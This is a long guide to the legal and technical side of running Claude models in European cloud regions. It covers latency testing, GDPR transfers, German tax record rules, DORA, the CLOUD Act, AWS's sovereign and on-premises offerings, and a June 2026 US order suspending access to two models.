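4. **Cover quiet and busy hours.** Early morning in Europe, late morning and mid-afternoon are a reasonable start, since American offices open during the European afternoon. If the same prompt takes longer to get a first token at 15:00 than at 05:00, the difference is mostly waiting for capacity.
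5. **Record three times for each request.** These are when the application sent it, when the first token arrived and when the last one did. Divide the number of output tokens by the time between the first and last tokens to get the generation speed.
6. **Keep the failures.** Count rejected requests and include the time spent on retries. Otherwise, a Region that turns away a tenth of its requests could look fast.
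7. **Compare the slow requests as well as the typical ones.** Report the median and the 95th percentile, the time within which 95 of every 100 requests finish. Waiting for capacity may barely affect the median.
8. **Match each result to its location.** On Bedrock, use the `inferenceRegion` field in CloudTrail. On Anthropic's API, the reply includes an `inference_geo` field.

London is a good place to compare all three options because AWS offers them there for Sonnet 5 on the same endpoint. In Ireland and Stockholm, the in-Region option uses a different endpoint, which could explain a difference in speed. Sending 100 requests per option, three times a day for five days, would total 4,500 requests and cost about $106 on Sonnet 5 with the insurer's prompt and answer lengths.

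Without matching measurements from before 20 April, a test that starts now can't show whether the April agreement made Claude faster in Europe. A customer who kept such timings for Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 could repeat the measurements, since AWS still offered both models with EU routing in November. But faster answers would be weak evidence that the agreement was the cause, because customers have been moving to newer models, which may have freed capacity on the old ones.

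## Working out which legal duties a European region meets

Companies that pay 10% more to keep Claude's processing in the EU often do so because of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR regulates how personal data leaves the EU but doesn't require it to stay. Using an EU Region can satisfy some other laws that depend on location, including Germany's rules on tax records. American courts can still reach data in an EU Region, because AWS and Anthropic are both American.

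| Duty or concern | What an EU Region does | What the customer still needs |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR rules on transfers | Avoids a transfer for inference and storage | A check for other transfers, such as support staff abroad |
| The rest of the GDPR | Nothing | A processor contract, a lawful reason to use the data, and security |
| German tax records | Satisfies the location rule | Full access for tax auditors |
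| EU rules for financial firms (DORA) | Helps, because the firm can name the locations | Contract terms, a register entry and an exit plan |
| US orders under the CLOUD Act | Doesn't prevent them | Less stored text, keys held outside AWS, or a provider outside US jurisdiction |

### Personal data under the GDPR

The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* names two of the legal routes for such transfers. One is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that a country protects data to an "essentially equivalent" standard. The other is standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved terms in which the recipient abroad accepts European duties.

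Suppose a recruitment agency in Hamburg uses Opus 5 to summarise CVs. If it uses EU routing from Frankfurt and keeps its logs there, inference and storage stay in the EU, and the agency needs neither an adequacy decision nor standard clauses for either. Under global routing, a CV could go to the United States or India, which has no adequacy decision. The transfer can still be lawful, because AWS includes the standard clauses in its data processing addendum. But the agency must tell applicants about the transfer, record it, and check that the law in each destination doesn't undermine the protection the clauses provide. That check is hard to keep up to date because AWS can add Regions to a global profile without notice.

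Breaking the transfer rules can cost up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract with any data processor, wherever the processor operates. The processor must follow the customer's documented instructions, keep the data secure, get permission before using subprocessors, and delete or return the data when the service ends. The agency needs this contract with AWS if it uses Bedrock, and with Anthropic if it uses Anthropic's own API. On its compliance page, Anthropic lists its data processing addendum alongside GDPR support "with regional processing within EU/EEA". The GDPR does not require regional processing, however, and regional processing alone is not enough for compliance.

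Choosing Frankfurt doesn't rule out every transfer. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, counts remote access from outside the EEA as a transfer and gives technical support as an example. If the agency pastes part of a CV into a support ticket and an engineer in Seattle opens it, that data has been transferred outside the EEA, even though Claude ran only in Frankfurt.

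Keeping inference in an EU Region avoids a transfer to the United States that the agency would otherwise have to justify, and the legal basis for such transfers is in dispute. Cornelißen argues that an EU Region is the wrong tool for GDPR compliance because the data is still subject to US law. That is a fair warning about US orders for data, but it undervalues the benefit of avoiding the transfer.

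### The court challenge to the Data Privacy Framework

The EU–US Data Privacy Framework is the Commission's adequacy decision for the United States, adopted on 10 July 2023. It covers only American companies that have certified under it, so customers should look up the exact company in the US government's public list. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the court struck down two earlier arrangements, Safe Harbor in 2015 and Privacy Shield in 2020, because US surveillance practices fell short of European standards.

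Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the new framework too. The court dismissed the case on 3 September 2025, which, as Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic data transfers* (2025) explains, left the framework as a valid legal basis for transfers. Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025. The notice in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025) gives four grounds:

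- **Independence.** Latombe disputes that the rules for appointing and dismissing judges protect the independence of the Data Protection Review Court, the US body that hears Europeans' complaints about surveillance.
- **Legal foundation.** The General Court looked at whether that body's founding text contains enough safeguards. Latombe argues that the kind of text matters as well, because EU law requires a tribunal "previously established by law".
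- **Bulk collection.** US agencies can collect data in bulk without prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The General Court accepted review after the event, which the Data Protection Review Court provides, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*.
- **Secret changes.** The US president can update the list of purposes for bulk collection in secret.

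In early December 2026 the appeal still appeared to be pending, so companies could continue to rely on the framework. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission’s Rejection of Latombe*, called it vulnerable to political shifts in Washington. Much of its protection comes from an October 2022 executive order, which a president can change without Congress.

If the Court of Justice annuls the framework because it finds US surveillance law inadequate, the standard contractual clauses that companies might use instead would also be weaker for transfers to the United States. The court upheld the clauses in 2020 when it struck down Privacy Shield, but it told companies to check whether the destination country's law undermines them.

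The Hamburg agency would not have to move its inference if it already used EU routing. A competitor on Anthropic's API would have a more urgent problem, because Anthropic stores that API's data only in the United States. Protection against a third adverse ruling is probably the best GDPR reason to pay for EU processing.

### London and Zurich

London and Zurich are outside the EEA, so sending personal data there from Hamburg is a transfer. The Commission has adequacy decisions for both the UK and Switzerland, so the agency would not need standard contractual clauses for either Region, but it would have to tell applicants about the transfer. Switzerland has had its decision since 2000. The UK's dates from 2021, and in December 2025 the Commission renewed it until December 2031.

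The answer changes with the duty:

| Rule or promise | The six EU Regions | London and Zurich |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | No transfer | A transfer that an adequacy decision covers |
| German tax records | No approval needed | Approval needed |
| DORA | The firm records the country | The firm records the country and considers the risks of a non-EU location |
| A contract that promises "EU only" | Kept | Broken |

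Section 393 of the fifth book of Germany's Social Code lets hospitals and health insurers process patient data in a cloud in the EU or in a country with an adequacy decision. It also requires a C5 security attestation and, if the country is outside the EU, an establishment in Germany. A German hospital may therefore be able to process patient records in Zurich, even though it would need the tax office's approval to keep its invoices there.

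British and Swiss privacy laws allow transfers to the EU, so customers in both countries face few obstacles when sending data there. A clinic in London that uses EU routing doesn't need special contract clauses when Bedrock runs its request in Paris.

### An invoice agent under German tax law

Section 146 of the Abgabenordnung, the German tax code, requires companies by default to keep and retain their books and tax records in Germany. Omnilex's copy of the code, *Abgabenordnung (AO)*, includes two relevant exceptions for electronic records. Under paragraph 2a, a company may keep them in one or more other EU member states without a permit. Under paragraph 2b, it needs the tax authority's approval to keep them outside the EU.

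Until the end of 2020, moving German records even to France needed approval, according to Ecovis KSO's *Relocation of Accounting* (2026), so older advice that they can't leave Germany without a permit is out of date.

Suppose a machine manufacturer in Stuttgart builds an agent to handle supplier invoices:

1. A supplier emails an invoice as a PDF, and the agent saves it.
2. The agent sends the invoice to Claude, which finds the supplier, the amount and the VAT, and proposes an account to book it to.
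3. The agent enters the result in the company's books and stores Claude's explanation with the PDF.

The PDF and the entry in the books are tax records. Claude's explanation may be one too if the company relies on it to justify the booking, so it matters where all three are stored, as the next table shows.

| Set-up | Storage location of the records | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Bedrock in-Region in Ireland, with records stored there | Ireland | Not needed |
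| EU routing from Frankfurt, with records stored there | Germany | Not needed |
| Bedrock in Zurich or London, with records stored there | Switzerland or the UK | Needed |
| Anthropic's API, with the company's only copy in the workspace | United States | Needed |
| Global routing from Frankfurt, with records stored there | Germany | Uncertain |

The last row is uncertain because "keeping" books may include more than storing them. KPMG's *Relocation of accounting abroad*, which describes the rule before the EU exception, notes that a relocation can also affect account allocation, data entry and the scanning of receipts. Claude's proposal in step 2 is account allocation. But the prompt is abroad for only a few seconds and Bedrock normally stores nothing there, so a tax office might well regard the inference as a calculation and the books as still in Germany. The manufacturer can avoid the question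 by using EU routing.

The tax rule and the GDPR also define third countries differently. Norway is in the EEA, so the GDPR's transfer restrictions don't apply to data sent there, but it is a third country under section 146. Microsoft's EU Data Boundary includes Norway and Switzerland, so a German company planning to keep tax records in Microsoft's office software should ask for a storage location in an EU member state.

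To get approval for a third country, the company must disclose where the system is or who runs it, have met its tax duties so far, guarantee the authorities full access to the data, and show that the move won't impair taxation. If the authority later learns of circumstances that impair taxation, it must withdraw approval and order the records back to the EU.

The application is free. FIM-Portal's *Verlagerung der elektronischen Buchführung ins Ausland Bewilligung* (2024), an official description of the customs version, gives an average processing time of three to four weeks. Applicants must give the exact location of the system and the name and address of any contractor. A company that needs approval for both tax and customs records must apply twice, and each company in a group must apply separately.

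A company that moves its electronic books to a third country without approval may have to pay €2,500 to €250,000. The same applies if it ignores an order to bring them back, fails to report a change of location or denies auditors access to the data. If a company has already moved its books without approval, Ecovis KSO advises it to apply retroactively. The tax office can let the books stay if the conditions are essentially met, but may still impose a penalty.

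The German finance ministry's draft law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Einführung einer Kassenpflicht, zur Bekämpfung von Steuerhinterziehung* (Bundesministerium der Finanzen, 2026), would lower the maximum penalty to €100,000 for an unapproved move, starting in 2028, and keep it at €250,000 for refusing auditors access. The ministry published the draft on 7 August, according to PwC Deutschland's *BMF* (2026).

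Storing records in Ireland satisfies only the location rule. Auditors must also have full access to the records, and the company must be able to make them readable without delay throughout the retention period. Section 146 also forbids changing an entry so that nobody can tell what it originally contained. An agent that overwrites its mistakes without preserving the original entries would break that rule wherever its server is located.

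None of this applies to every use of Claude. Cornelißen points out that a coding assistant that reads source code isn't keeping books.

### Financial firms under DORA

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation that has applied since January 2025, governs how banks, insurers and other financial firms manage their technology suppliers. It requires firms to know where their suppliers store and process data but, according to its recitals, doesn't oblige anyone to do either in the EU.

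Article 30 requires the contract to name the countries or regions where the supplier provides the service and where it processes and stores data. The supplier must give notice before changing any of them. Firms also keep a register of their technology contracts for supervisors, with separate fields for storage and processing locations.

A Dublin bank that runs Opus 5 in-Region on Bedrock can enter Ireland for both. With EU routing, Bedrock may process the bank's requests in any of six countries, but the entry is stable because AWS promises never to change the list of Regions in a geographic profile. Global routing is much harder to reconcile with Article 30's notice rule, so a bank that wants to use it should have its contract require advance notice of new locations.

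DORA applies stricter rules when a service supports one of a bank's critical or important functions, such as deciding on loans. The contract must give the bank and its supervisors the right to inspect and audit the provider. The bank must also examine the chain of subcontractors, including where they are, and be able to object to significant changes to that chain.

On 18 November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities published their first list of critical technology providers under DORA. The 19 companies on it included Amazon's Luxembourg company, Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, but not Anthropic. The authorities can demand information from a listed company, inspect it and issue recommendations. Designation reflects how much the financial sector depends on a company and doesn't certify the quality of its services. Each bank remains responsible for its own use of AWS.

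When a bank buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic is its technology provider, and the bank must negotiate the contract terms DORA requires with it. When the bank uses Bedrock, the provider is AWS. It is less obvious whether Anthropic then counts as a subcontractor, because it supplies the model but doesn't run the service or see the prompts. DORA's register covers subcontractors whose failure would disrupt a critical service. AWS customers also lost access when Anthropic halted Fable 5 in June, so the bank has good reason to include Anthropic in its risk assessment even if its lawyers decide Anthropic isn't formally a subcontractor.

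The bank also needs a documented and tested exit plan for critical functions. It should plan for losing AWS and for losing Claude:

| What the bank loses | A possible replacement | What the replacement doesn't solve |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | The Google-managed version of Claude, in a European region | The bank still depends on Anthropic |
| Claude | Another developer's model on Bedrock, in the same Region | The bank still depends on AWS |
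| Both at once | Another developer's model on another cloud or the bank's own machines | The bank must test different prompts, controls and results |

### The CLOUD Act objection

The most serious objection to relying on a European Region is that US authorities may still be able to obtain data stored there. In 2013 US investigators obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and in 2016 an appeals court agreed that the warrant didn't cover data stored abroad. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which extended such warrants to data that US providers store abroad. The government obtained a new warrant under the act, and the Court declared the case moot.

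The key provision is section 2713 of title 18 of the US Code, which Cornelißen reproduces in full. It requires communications and cloud providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether it is "within or outside of the United States". Even if a European customer's contract is with Amazon's Luxembourg company, a US court can treat data held by that company as under the American parent's control if the parent can obtain it.

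To get the content of communications, investigators normally need a warrant from a judge, who must find probable cause that the content includes evidence of a crime. The act doesn't let officials search European data centres at will. US intelligence agencies work under separate laws, which were at issue in the Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield cases.

An American order can also conflict with EU law. Article 48 of the GDPR makes a foreign court's order to hand over personal data enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty, although the GDPR's other grounds for a transfer may still apply. In 2019 the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor concluded that a CLOUD Act order alone will rarely make a disclosure lawful. AWS could therefore face contempt of court in America if it refused an order and a GDPR fine in Europe if it complied.

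The CLOUD Act gives providers a specific way to challenge an order that conflicts with foreign law, but only if the foreign country has an agreement with the United States. Britain and Australia have one. The EU began talks in 2019 and still had no agreement at the end of 2025. A provider that receives an order for data in an EU Region such as Frankfurt can ask the court to weigh the conflict under general legal principles, but the result is less certain than it would be for data in London.

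### How well the safeguards answer it

France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, has weighed these safeguards in a case about AWS. Doctolib, a medical booking service, used Amazon's Luxembourg company to host vaccination appointment data in France and Germany. Doctors' unions and patient groups asked the court to suspend the arrangement because US authorities might demand the data.

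The court refused in March 2021. It accepted that such a demand was possible, but found the protection sufficient for the data involved. AWS had promised to challenge general requests for access, and a trusted third party in France held the encryption keys. The appointment data didn't include the medical reasons that made someone eligible for a vaccine, and Doctolib deleted it within three months.

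A customer can't copy this protection completely with Claude. AWS can store encrypted appointments without being able to read them, but Claude needs readable text to summarise a CV or an invoice. In its 2020 recommendations on transfers, the EDPB considered cloud services that need readable data in countries where the authorities' powers go too far, and could think of no technical measure that would effectively prevent access. That passage is about data sent outside the EEA, so it doesn't make inference in Frankfurt unlawful, but the same technical limit applies there.

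AWS's main technical safeguard is zero operator access. When it launched Opus 4.7, AWS claimed that prompts and responses are "never visible to Anthropic or AWS operators". If the claim is right, an administrator can't log in to a machine and copy a prompt while Claude is processing it. Bedrock normally keeps no copy afterwards, so a later warrant would yield no prompt from the inference machines.

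The claim of zero operator access is about people, though. AWS's software still handles the text, and AWS designs that software and can change it. American courts haven't settled whether they can force a company to build access that doesn't exist. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock an iPhone, but it withdrew the case before an appeals court could rule. Zero operator access therefore makes disclosure much harder in practice, but AWS still controls the system. There are also exceptions, since AWS staff may review the text that AWS retains from Fable.

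Customer-held keys protect stored text better than text in use. A key that the customer manages inside AWS's key service still depends on a system AWS runs, but if the key is held outside AWS, the customer can refuse to decrypt.

| Text | Can AWS's systems read it? | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt during inference | Yes | Zero operator access, and no copy afterwards |
| Logs encrypted with a key in AWS's key service | Yes, when the key's settings allow it | Access rules, and AWS's promise to challenge orders |
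| Logs encrypted with a key held outside AWS | Only while the key holder allows it | The key holder can refuse |
| Prompts that the customer never logs | Not after inference | There is nothing to hand over |

AWS promises in its data processing terms to challenge orders that are too broad or conflict with EU law, to refer the authorities to the customer where possible, and to notify the customer if it can. These promises are enforceable, and an investigator may prefer to ask a bank in Dublin directly. However, AWS must comply if its challenge fails, and a US court can forbid it to tell the customer.

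The published record is somewhat reassuring. Since 2020, AWS has reported how often it has given the US government content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. In 2025 the number was still zero. The figure covers stored content, so it is most relevant to logs and files, and a court could still order disclosure in the future. Microsoft has a similar record, but in June 2025 its legal director in France told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he couldn't guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without French consent.

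For the Hamburg agency, the remaining risk is small. To obtain its applicants' CVs, an American investigator would need a reason to want them, a warrant, and stored data to collect. A defence ministry or a company in a dispute with the US government would have to judge the same facts differently.

Both can reduce the risk by sending Claude less data. The EDPB accepts pseudonymisation as an effective safeguard if only the exporter can link the data back to a person, and if the authorities can't do so with other information they have. The agency could replace each applicant's name with a code and keep the list of names on its own server. This works less well for a CV than for an invoice number or a customer account, because a list of employers and dates can identify someone without a name.

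An organisation that can't accept the remaining exposure has to change who controls the machines. Cornelißen suggests using a European provider or running a model on the organisation's own hardware. Amazon offers the AWS European Sovereign Cloud as an alternative, but Amazon still owns it.

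## Deciding whether a sovereign cloud or an on-premises installation is needed

A European organisation that needs more than an EU Region has two Amazon options. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud is a separate cloud that EU residents run from within the EU, but it had no Claude models in November 2026. AWS AI Factories are machines that AWS installs and operates in a customer's own data centre, and they have been able to run Claude since the start of December. Both depend on an American company, so Claude would probably stop running on either if the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off European users, as it did with two models in June.

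### Three needs that "sovereignty" combines

Suppliers and politicians use "sovereignty" for at least three different needs, and a product that meets one may do nothing for the others.

| Need | Question that reveals it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Known location | Is it enough that the data stays in a named country or in the EU? | Companies with tax, contract or privacy rules, and most public offices |
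| Independent operation | Would it matter if foreign staff could reach the system, or a foreign court could give its owner orders? | Ministries, police forces, courts and some hospitals |
| Secure supply | What would stop working tomorrow if a foreign government cut off the service? | Power grids, ambulance control rooms and armed forces |

The decision depends partly on how long an organisation can manage without Claude and whether it can accept an American court's power over its data. An ambulance control room that uses Claude to summarise emergency calls could lose the service overnight even if every call stayed in Ireland. A tax office that uses it to sort old letters could wait three weeks for access to return, but might not accept an American court's power over the letters.

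AWS divides the subject differently in *AWS European Sovereign Cloud* (Help Net Security, 2026), a sponsored article by Mustafa Isik, the AWS executive in charge of the product's technology. The article separates data sovereignty (where data is and which operators can reach it) from operational sovereignty (whether the cloud keeps working through a disruption, and how independent and transparent it is). This division is useful for engineers, but it has no category for who owns the provider, which is the critics' main concern.

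### What EU buyers ask for

The European Commission scores the sovereignty of the cloud services it buys. In April 2026 it awarded four providers a €180 million contract to supply sovereign cloud services to EU institutions. The Commission's *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026) describes two measures: a level, called SEAL, that a provider must reach, and an overall score based on 48 criteria in eight categories, including legal jurisdiction, supply chain and environmental sustainability.

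SEAL levels run from 0 to 4. Bidders had to reach at least SEAL-2, at which a service follows EU law without customers having to add their own technical protection, according to The Brussels Times' *Cloud sovereignty in focus as EU firms face new procurement standards* (2026). At SEAL-3, suppliers outside the EU can't disrupt the service, according to ITPro's *European Commission awards digital sovereignty contracts, backs Google Cloud involvement*. SEAL-4 requires an EU supply chain from chips to software, and none of the four winners reached it.

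AWS was not among the four winners, but a group that uses American technology was. Scaleway, StackIT, and Post Telecom with its partners OVHcloud and CleverCloud reached SEAL-3. The fourth winner, a group led by the Belgian telecoms company Proximus, reached SEAL-2. It uses the French AI developer Mistral and S3NS, a joint venture between the French defence company Thales and Google Cloud, according to the European Commission's *Commission advances cloud sovereignty through strategic procurement* (2026). The Commission concluded that non-European technology can meet the minimum if the provider operates it within a strict enough framework.

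These criteria apply to the EU's own institutions. The Commission encourages other buyers to use them, but a city council in Spain doesn't have to.

A wider rule is on its way. On 3 June the Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would set four "Union assurance levels" for cloud providers that sell to the public sector. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), by the law firm Covington, explains what each would require:

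| Level | Main requirement | Could an American-owned provider qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrastructure, assets and customer data in the EU | Yes, if it guarantees that it doesn't have to report unexploited security flaws to foreign authorities |
| 2 | All operating staff in the EU too, an EU cloud security certificate and a full list of software components | Yes, if it has measures to keep out foreign authorities, keep the service running and avoid exposure to foreign sanctions and trade controls |
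| 3 | EU ownership and control | Only if the Commission formally recognises its home country |
| 4 | EU ownership and control without exceptions, effective control of all the software and a high-level security certificate | No |

Nearly every cloud provider with public-sector customers would have to meet level 1. Member states would assess the risks in sectors such as energy, healthcare, transport, water, policing and defence to decide where a higher level is necessary. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* puts defence in the most critical tier. Private companies in essential sectors could carry out similar assessments, and the Commission could later require them to.

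Level 2 has a condition that is awkward for anyone selling Claude, because the US order in June was a trade control and Anthropic had to obey it within hours. A cloud provider might argue that the condition covers only its own service, not the models on it. It's unclear from Covington's account whether that is correct, so a hospital or ministry that expects to need level 2 should ask its lawyers before building anything on Claude.

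Level 3 looks even harder for AWS. To recognise the United States, the Commission would have to find, among other things, that the US government can't compel cloud providers to degrade or disrupt their services. The US would also need an adequacy decision under the GDPR, and the current one is under appeal.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on 18 November, still describes a proposal. It reports that several EU organisations support the act, while others, mostly outside the EU, complain that it is discriminatory. Pressure for some kind of rule is strong. Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that lawmakers were pushing that month to reduce dependence on foreign providers.

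Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), by Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion, argues that the act is more likely to preserve the status quo. Warso and Irion object that the Commission describes dependence on foreign clouds as a problem of sovereignty but treats it as one of information security. A well-protected American cloud can do well under security rules without Europe becoming less dependent on it.

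### What the AWS European Sovereign Cloud separates

Amazon opened the European Sovereign Cloud on 15 January 2026 with one Region (eusc-de-east-1) in Brandenburg, Germany. Amazon (2026) describes the cloud as physically and logically separate from every other AWS Region. It has its own systems for user permissions, billing and usage records, so the information customers create about their set-up also stays in the EU.

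Because of that separation, customers who move to the AWS European Sovereign Cloud have to start again with separate accounts and web addresses, and older versions of common tools don't recognise it. *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (EUSC)* (Wittig, 2026) describes how Andreas Wittig, who sells software for AWS users, moved a product there in the first months. In March several AWS services were missing, the Region had two groups of data centres where Wittig expected at least three, and the same two people answered every support request. AWS has since closed some of these gaps. By May it had added a service Wittig had lacked, which manages staff access across accounts.

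Only EU residents operate the cloud, and Amazon promises that it can run indefinitely if cut off from the rest of the world. In extreme cases, authorised EU-resident employees can access a copy of the source code needed to maintain it. These measures protect against a cut cable or a failure in Virginia, but only partly against a hostile order. Staff could keep existing services running for a time, but they would eventually need new chips and security updates, and would have to write the updates themselves.

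Amazon set up a new parent company and three subsidiaries for the cloud, all under German law. Their managers are EU citizens who must follow European law and act in the cloud's best interest. The advisory board has three Amazon employees and two independent members, one of whom is a retired French general who held a senior NATO command.

Amazon plans to invest more than €7.8 billion in its sovereign cloud in Germany by 2040, according to Fröhlich and Söldner in *AWS Sovereign Cloud*, or roughly half a billion euros a year for everything the cloud offers. Anthropic alone has committed to pay Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years. The sovereign cloud is small by the standards of the companies that run frontier models, which may limit how much AI it can host.

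### Whether the German companies are independent

Critics accept most of the engineering but object to the ownership. Wittig thought AWS had done "a great job" technically, but noted that critics question the German companies' legal independence because they are subsidiaries of the American company. Amazon could have used its model in China, where outside companies operate the AWS Regions, but AWS operates the European cloud itself.

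AWS replies that European managers would have to refuse an unlawful order and that its Nitro hardware prevents any employee from reading data on a running server. Both safeguards make secret or casual access much less likely.

Amazon is still the owner, though. Under German company law, the shareholders of a GmbH (a private limited company) can replace its managers and give them binding instructions, as long as the instructions are lawful. The test under the CLOUD Act is whether the parent controls the data, and Amazon would argue that it has built a system in which it doesn't. No court has ruled on the question for this cloud, so a customer who chooses it is relying on a good but untested argument.

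Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, supports the project but does not vouch for it. Its president, Claudia Plattner, said at the launch that the future of the big American clouds in Europe lies in separately operated offerings like this one, and that the BSI would closely monitor how AWS implements the sovereignty features.

### Which models it has

The legal argument makes no practical difference for now to anyone who wants Claude, because AWS listed no Claude model in the Sovereign Cloud on 1 November. It did list two of Amazon's own text models, Nova Pro and Nova Lite. Amazon first released both in December 2024, so a customer there was using technology almost two years old.

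The choice of models in the Sovereign Cloud has also grown more slowly than AWS suggested. In May, AWS announced that Nova 2 Lite and open-weight models from Mistral and OpenAI would arrive there in the coming months. The November table lists Nova 2 Lite as available from 26 AWS Regions, but not from the Sovereign Cloud.

By early December, there was no sign that AWS had added Claude to its Sovereign Cloud or set a date for doing so. AWS directs Sovereign Cloud customers to the same table as its other customers, so a change would appear there.

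AWS hasn't explained the absence. One possible reason is limited capacity, since Claude needs many of the scarcest chips. Another is Anthropic's security conditions, because anyone who copies a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) has a working copy of the model. Either obstacle could disappear within months or last for years.

### Claude in the customer's own data centre

AWS announced Claude for AI Factories at its re:Invent conference in Las Vegas on 1 December, and Amazon published the details the next day. AI Factories were already a year old, but Claude could now run outside a cloud provider's own data centres for the first time.

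| Part | Who is responsible |
|---|---|
| Floor space and electricity | The customer |
| AI chips, network, storage and databases | AWS supplies them |
| Daily operation and maintenance | AWS, to the standards of its own Regions |
| Access to Claude | AWS, through Bedrock |
| Who may share the installation | The customer |

The installation can use Amazon's Trainium chips or Nvidia's. Developers still call Claude through the Bedrock interface, so an application that already runs on Bedrock should need few changes. A customer can keep the installation to itself or share it with what Amazon calls "trusted communities". A government could buy one for all its agencies, or a group of hospitals could share one.

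The models include Opus, Sonnet, Haiku and Fable. *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Fable is available only in a limited number of regions. In Europe, customers of ordinary Bedrock can reach Fable only through global routing. If AWS offered Fable in a European AI Factory, customers could choose to have their Fable requests processed in Europe for the first time since June. *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models are also coming to AI Factories, so one installation could hold a replacement from another developer.

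### How the isolation works

Amazon's isolation claim depends on Nitro v7, the newest version of the hardware that separates a customer's work from the people who run the machine. Amazon says Nitro v7 extends zero operator access to both kinds of chip, so neither AWS nor Anthropic should be able to read prompts or answers.

The isolation probably has to protect Anthropic from the customer as well. AWS controls physical access to its own data centres, but an AI Factory puts Claude, Anthropic's most valuable asset, in the customer's building. Amazon says it meets the security requirements that Anthropic set. It also named Nitro v7 as one reason Anthropic agreed to on-premises use for the first time, according to Сизов (2026), in *AWS вперше робить Anthropic Claude доступним локально*. The customer houses the machine but AWS operates it, so having an AI Factory is not the same as owning a copy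 of Claude.

A customer that wants Fable on its premises needs to know whether the model's 30-day retention rule applies in an AI Factory. If it does, a copy of the text has to be somewhere that AWS employees can read it. If it doesn't, Anthropic has made an exception to its own safety policy.

The same announcement included Claude Managed Agents for Amazon Bedrock, a preview service for building programs that carry out long tasks with Claude. The service runs in AWS rather than on the customer's premises, and Bedrock stores the agents' memory and session history there. An organisation that bought an AI Factory to keep its text on its own premises could end up sending that text to AWS if it connected its documents to the service.

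### Akbank and the open questions

Akbank, a large Turkish bank, is the best-known early customer. Wheatley wrote that it "is using" Claude on its premises for customer support and risk management. But Amazon listed Akbank among organisations "looking to bring Claude on-premises", along with two others outside the EU, the Brazilian oil company Petrobras and the Brazilian legal software firm Forlex. Amazon has good reason to advertise a working installation, so its wording suggests that Akbank's was still a plan.

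The public information is too limited to support a purchase. KBY Technologies' *Claude On Premises* (2026), a British trade article, found no price, no list of countries and no statement on whether the offer was fully available or in preview. KBY expects the offer to suit only organisations with strict rules and large budgets. That seems right, since AWS has to install and staff what amounts to a small private Region.

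A European buyer should get written answers to these questions, several of which KBY also suggests:

- Does AWS offer this in our country, when could it start, and what is the minimum commitment?
- Who owns the hardware, and what happens to it and our data if we leave?
- Which AWS staff can enter the building or connect remotely, and do they all live in the EU?
- Which logs and measurements leave the site, and where do they go?
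- Who decides when a Claude version is replaced or withdrawn?
- How long would Claude keep working if the connection to AWS failed, or if AWS or Anthropic had to withdraw it?

EU-resident staff operate Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud. When Amazon launched it, the company said that customers with stricter needs could add AI Factories in places they choose, including their own data centres. An AI Factory that ran Claude and was operated by those staff would come closer to what European ministries have asked for than anything else Amazon sells. Amazon hasn't said that it offers this combination, so a ministry should ask about that first.

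### The US order of June 2026

On 12 June, the US government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, whether they were in the United States or abroad. The directive applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department.

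Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says this was to ensure compliance and that no other Claude model was affected. Some news reports wrongly said that only users outside the United States lost access.

The letter gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic had seen a demonstration of the technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards. The demonstration found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and Anthropic said other public models could find them too. Anthropic obeyed but disputed the decision. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had still not explained the controls when they ended on 30 June.

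The damage was modest for most European users. Companies using Opus or Sonnet noticed no change, but any that had switched to Fable in the three days since its launch had to switch back for 19 days. The lasting effect was on expectations, because European governments had seen Washington cut off their citizens' access to a commercial AI model in one evening, without a public process.

### Whether servers in Europe would have helped

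They would not, and the June events are strong evidence of this. On 11 June, a Swedish company could still run Fable 5 entirely in Stockholm, but the next day it lost access to the model along with everyone else.

The order applied to people based on their nationality, regardless of where the machines were. A German engineer was a foreign national under the order whether in Munich or San Francisco. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide for the law firm's clients, advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on their AI users' nationality.

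The Sovereign Cloud would have faced an extra difficulty if it had offered Fable. Its defining feature is that EU residents run it, and the US presumably regards most of them as foreign nationals. A US order of this kind could therefore forbid the staffing rule that reassures a European ministry.

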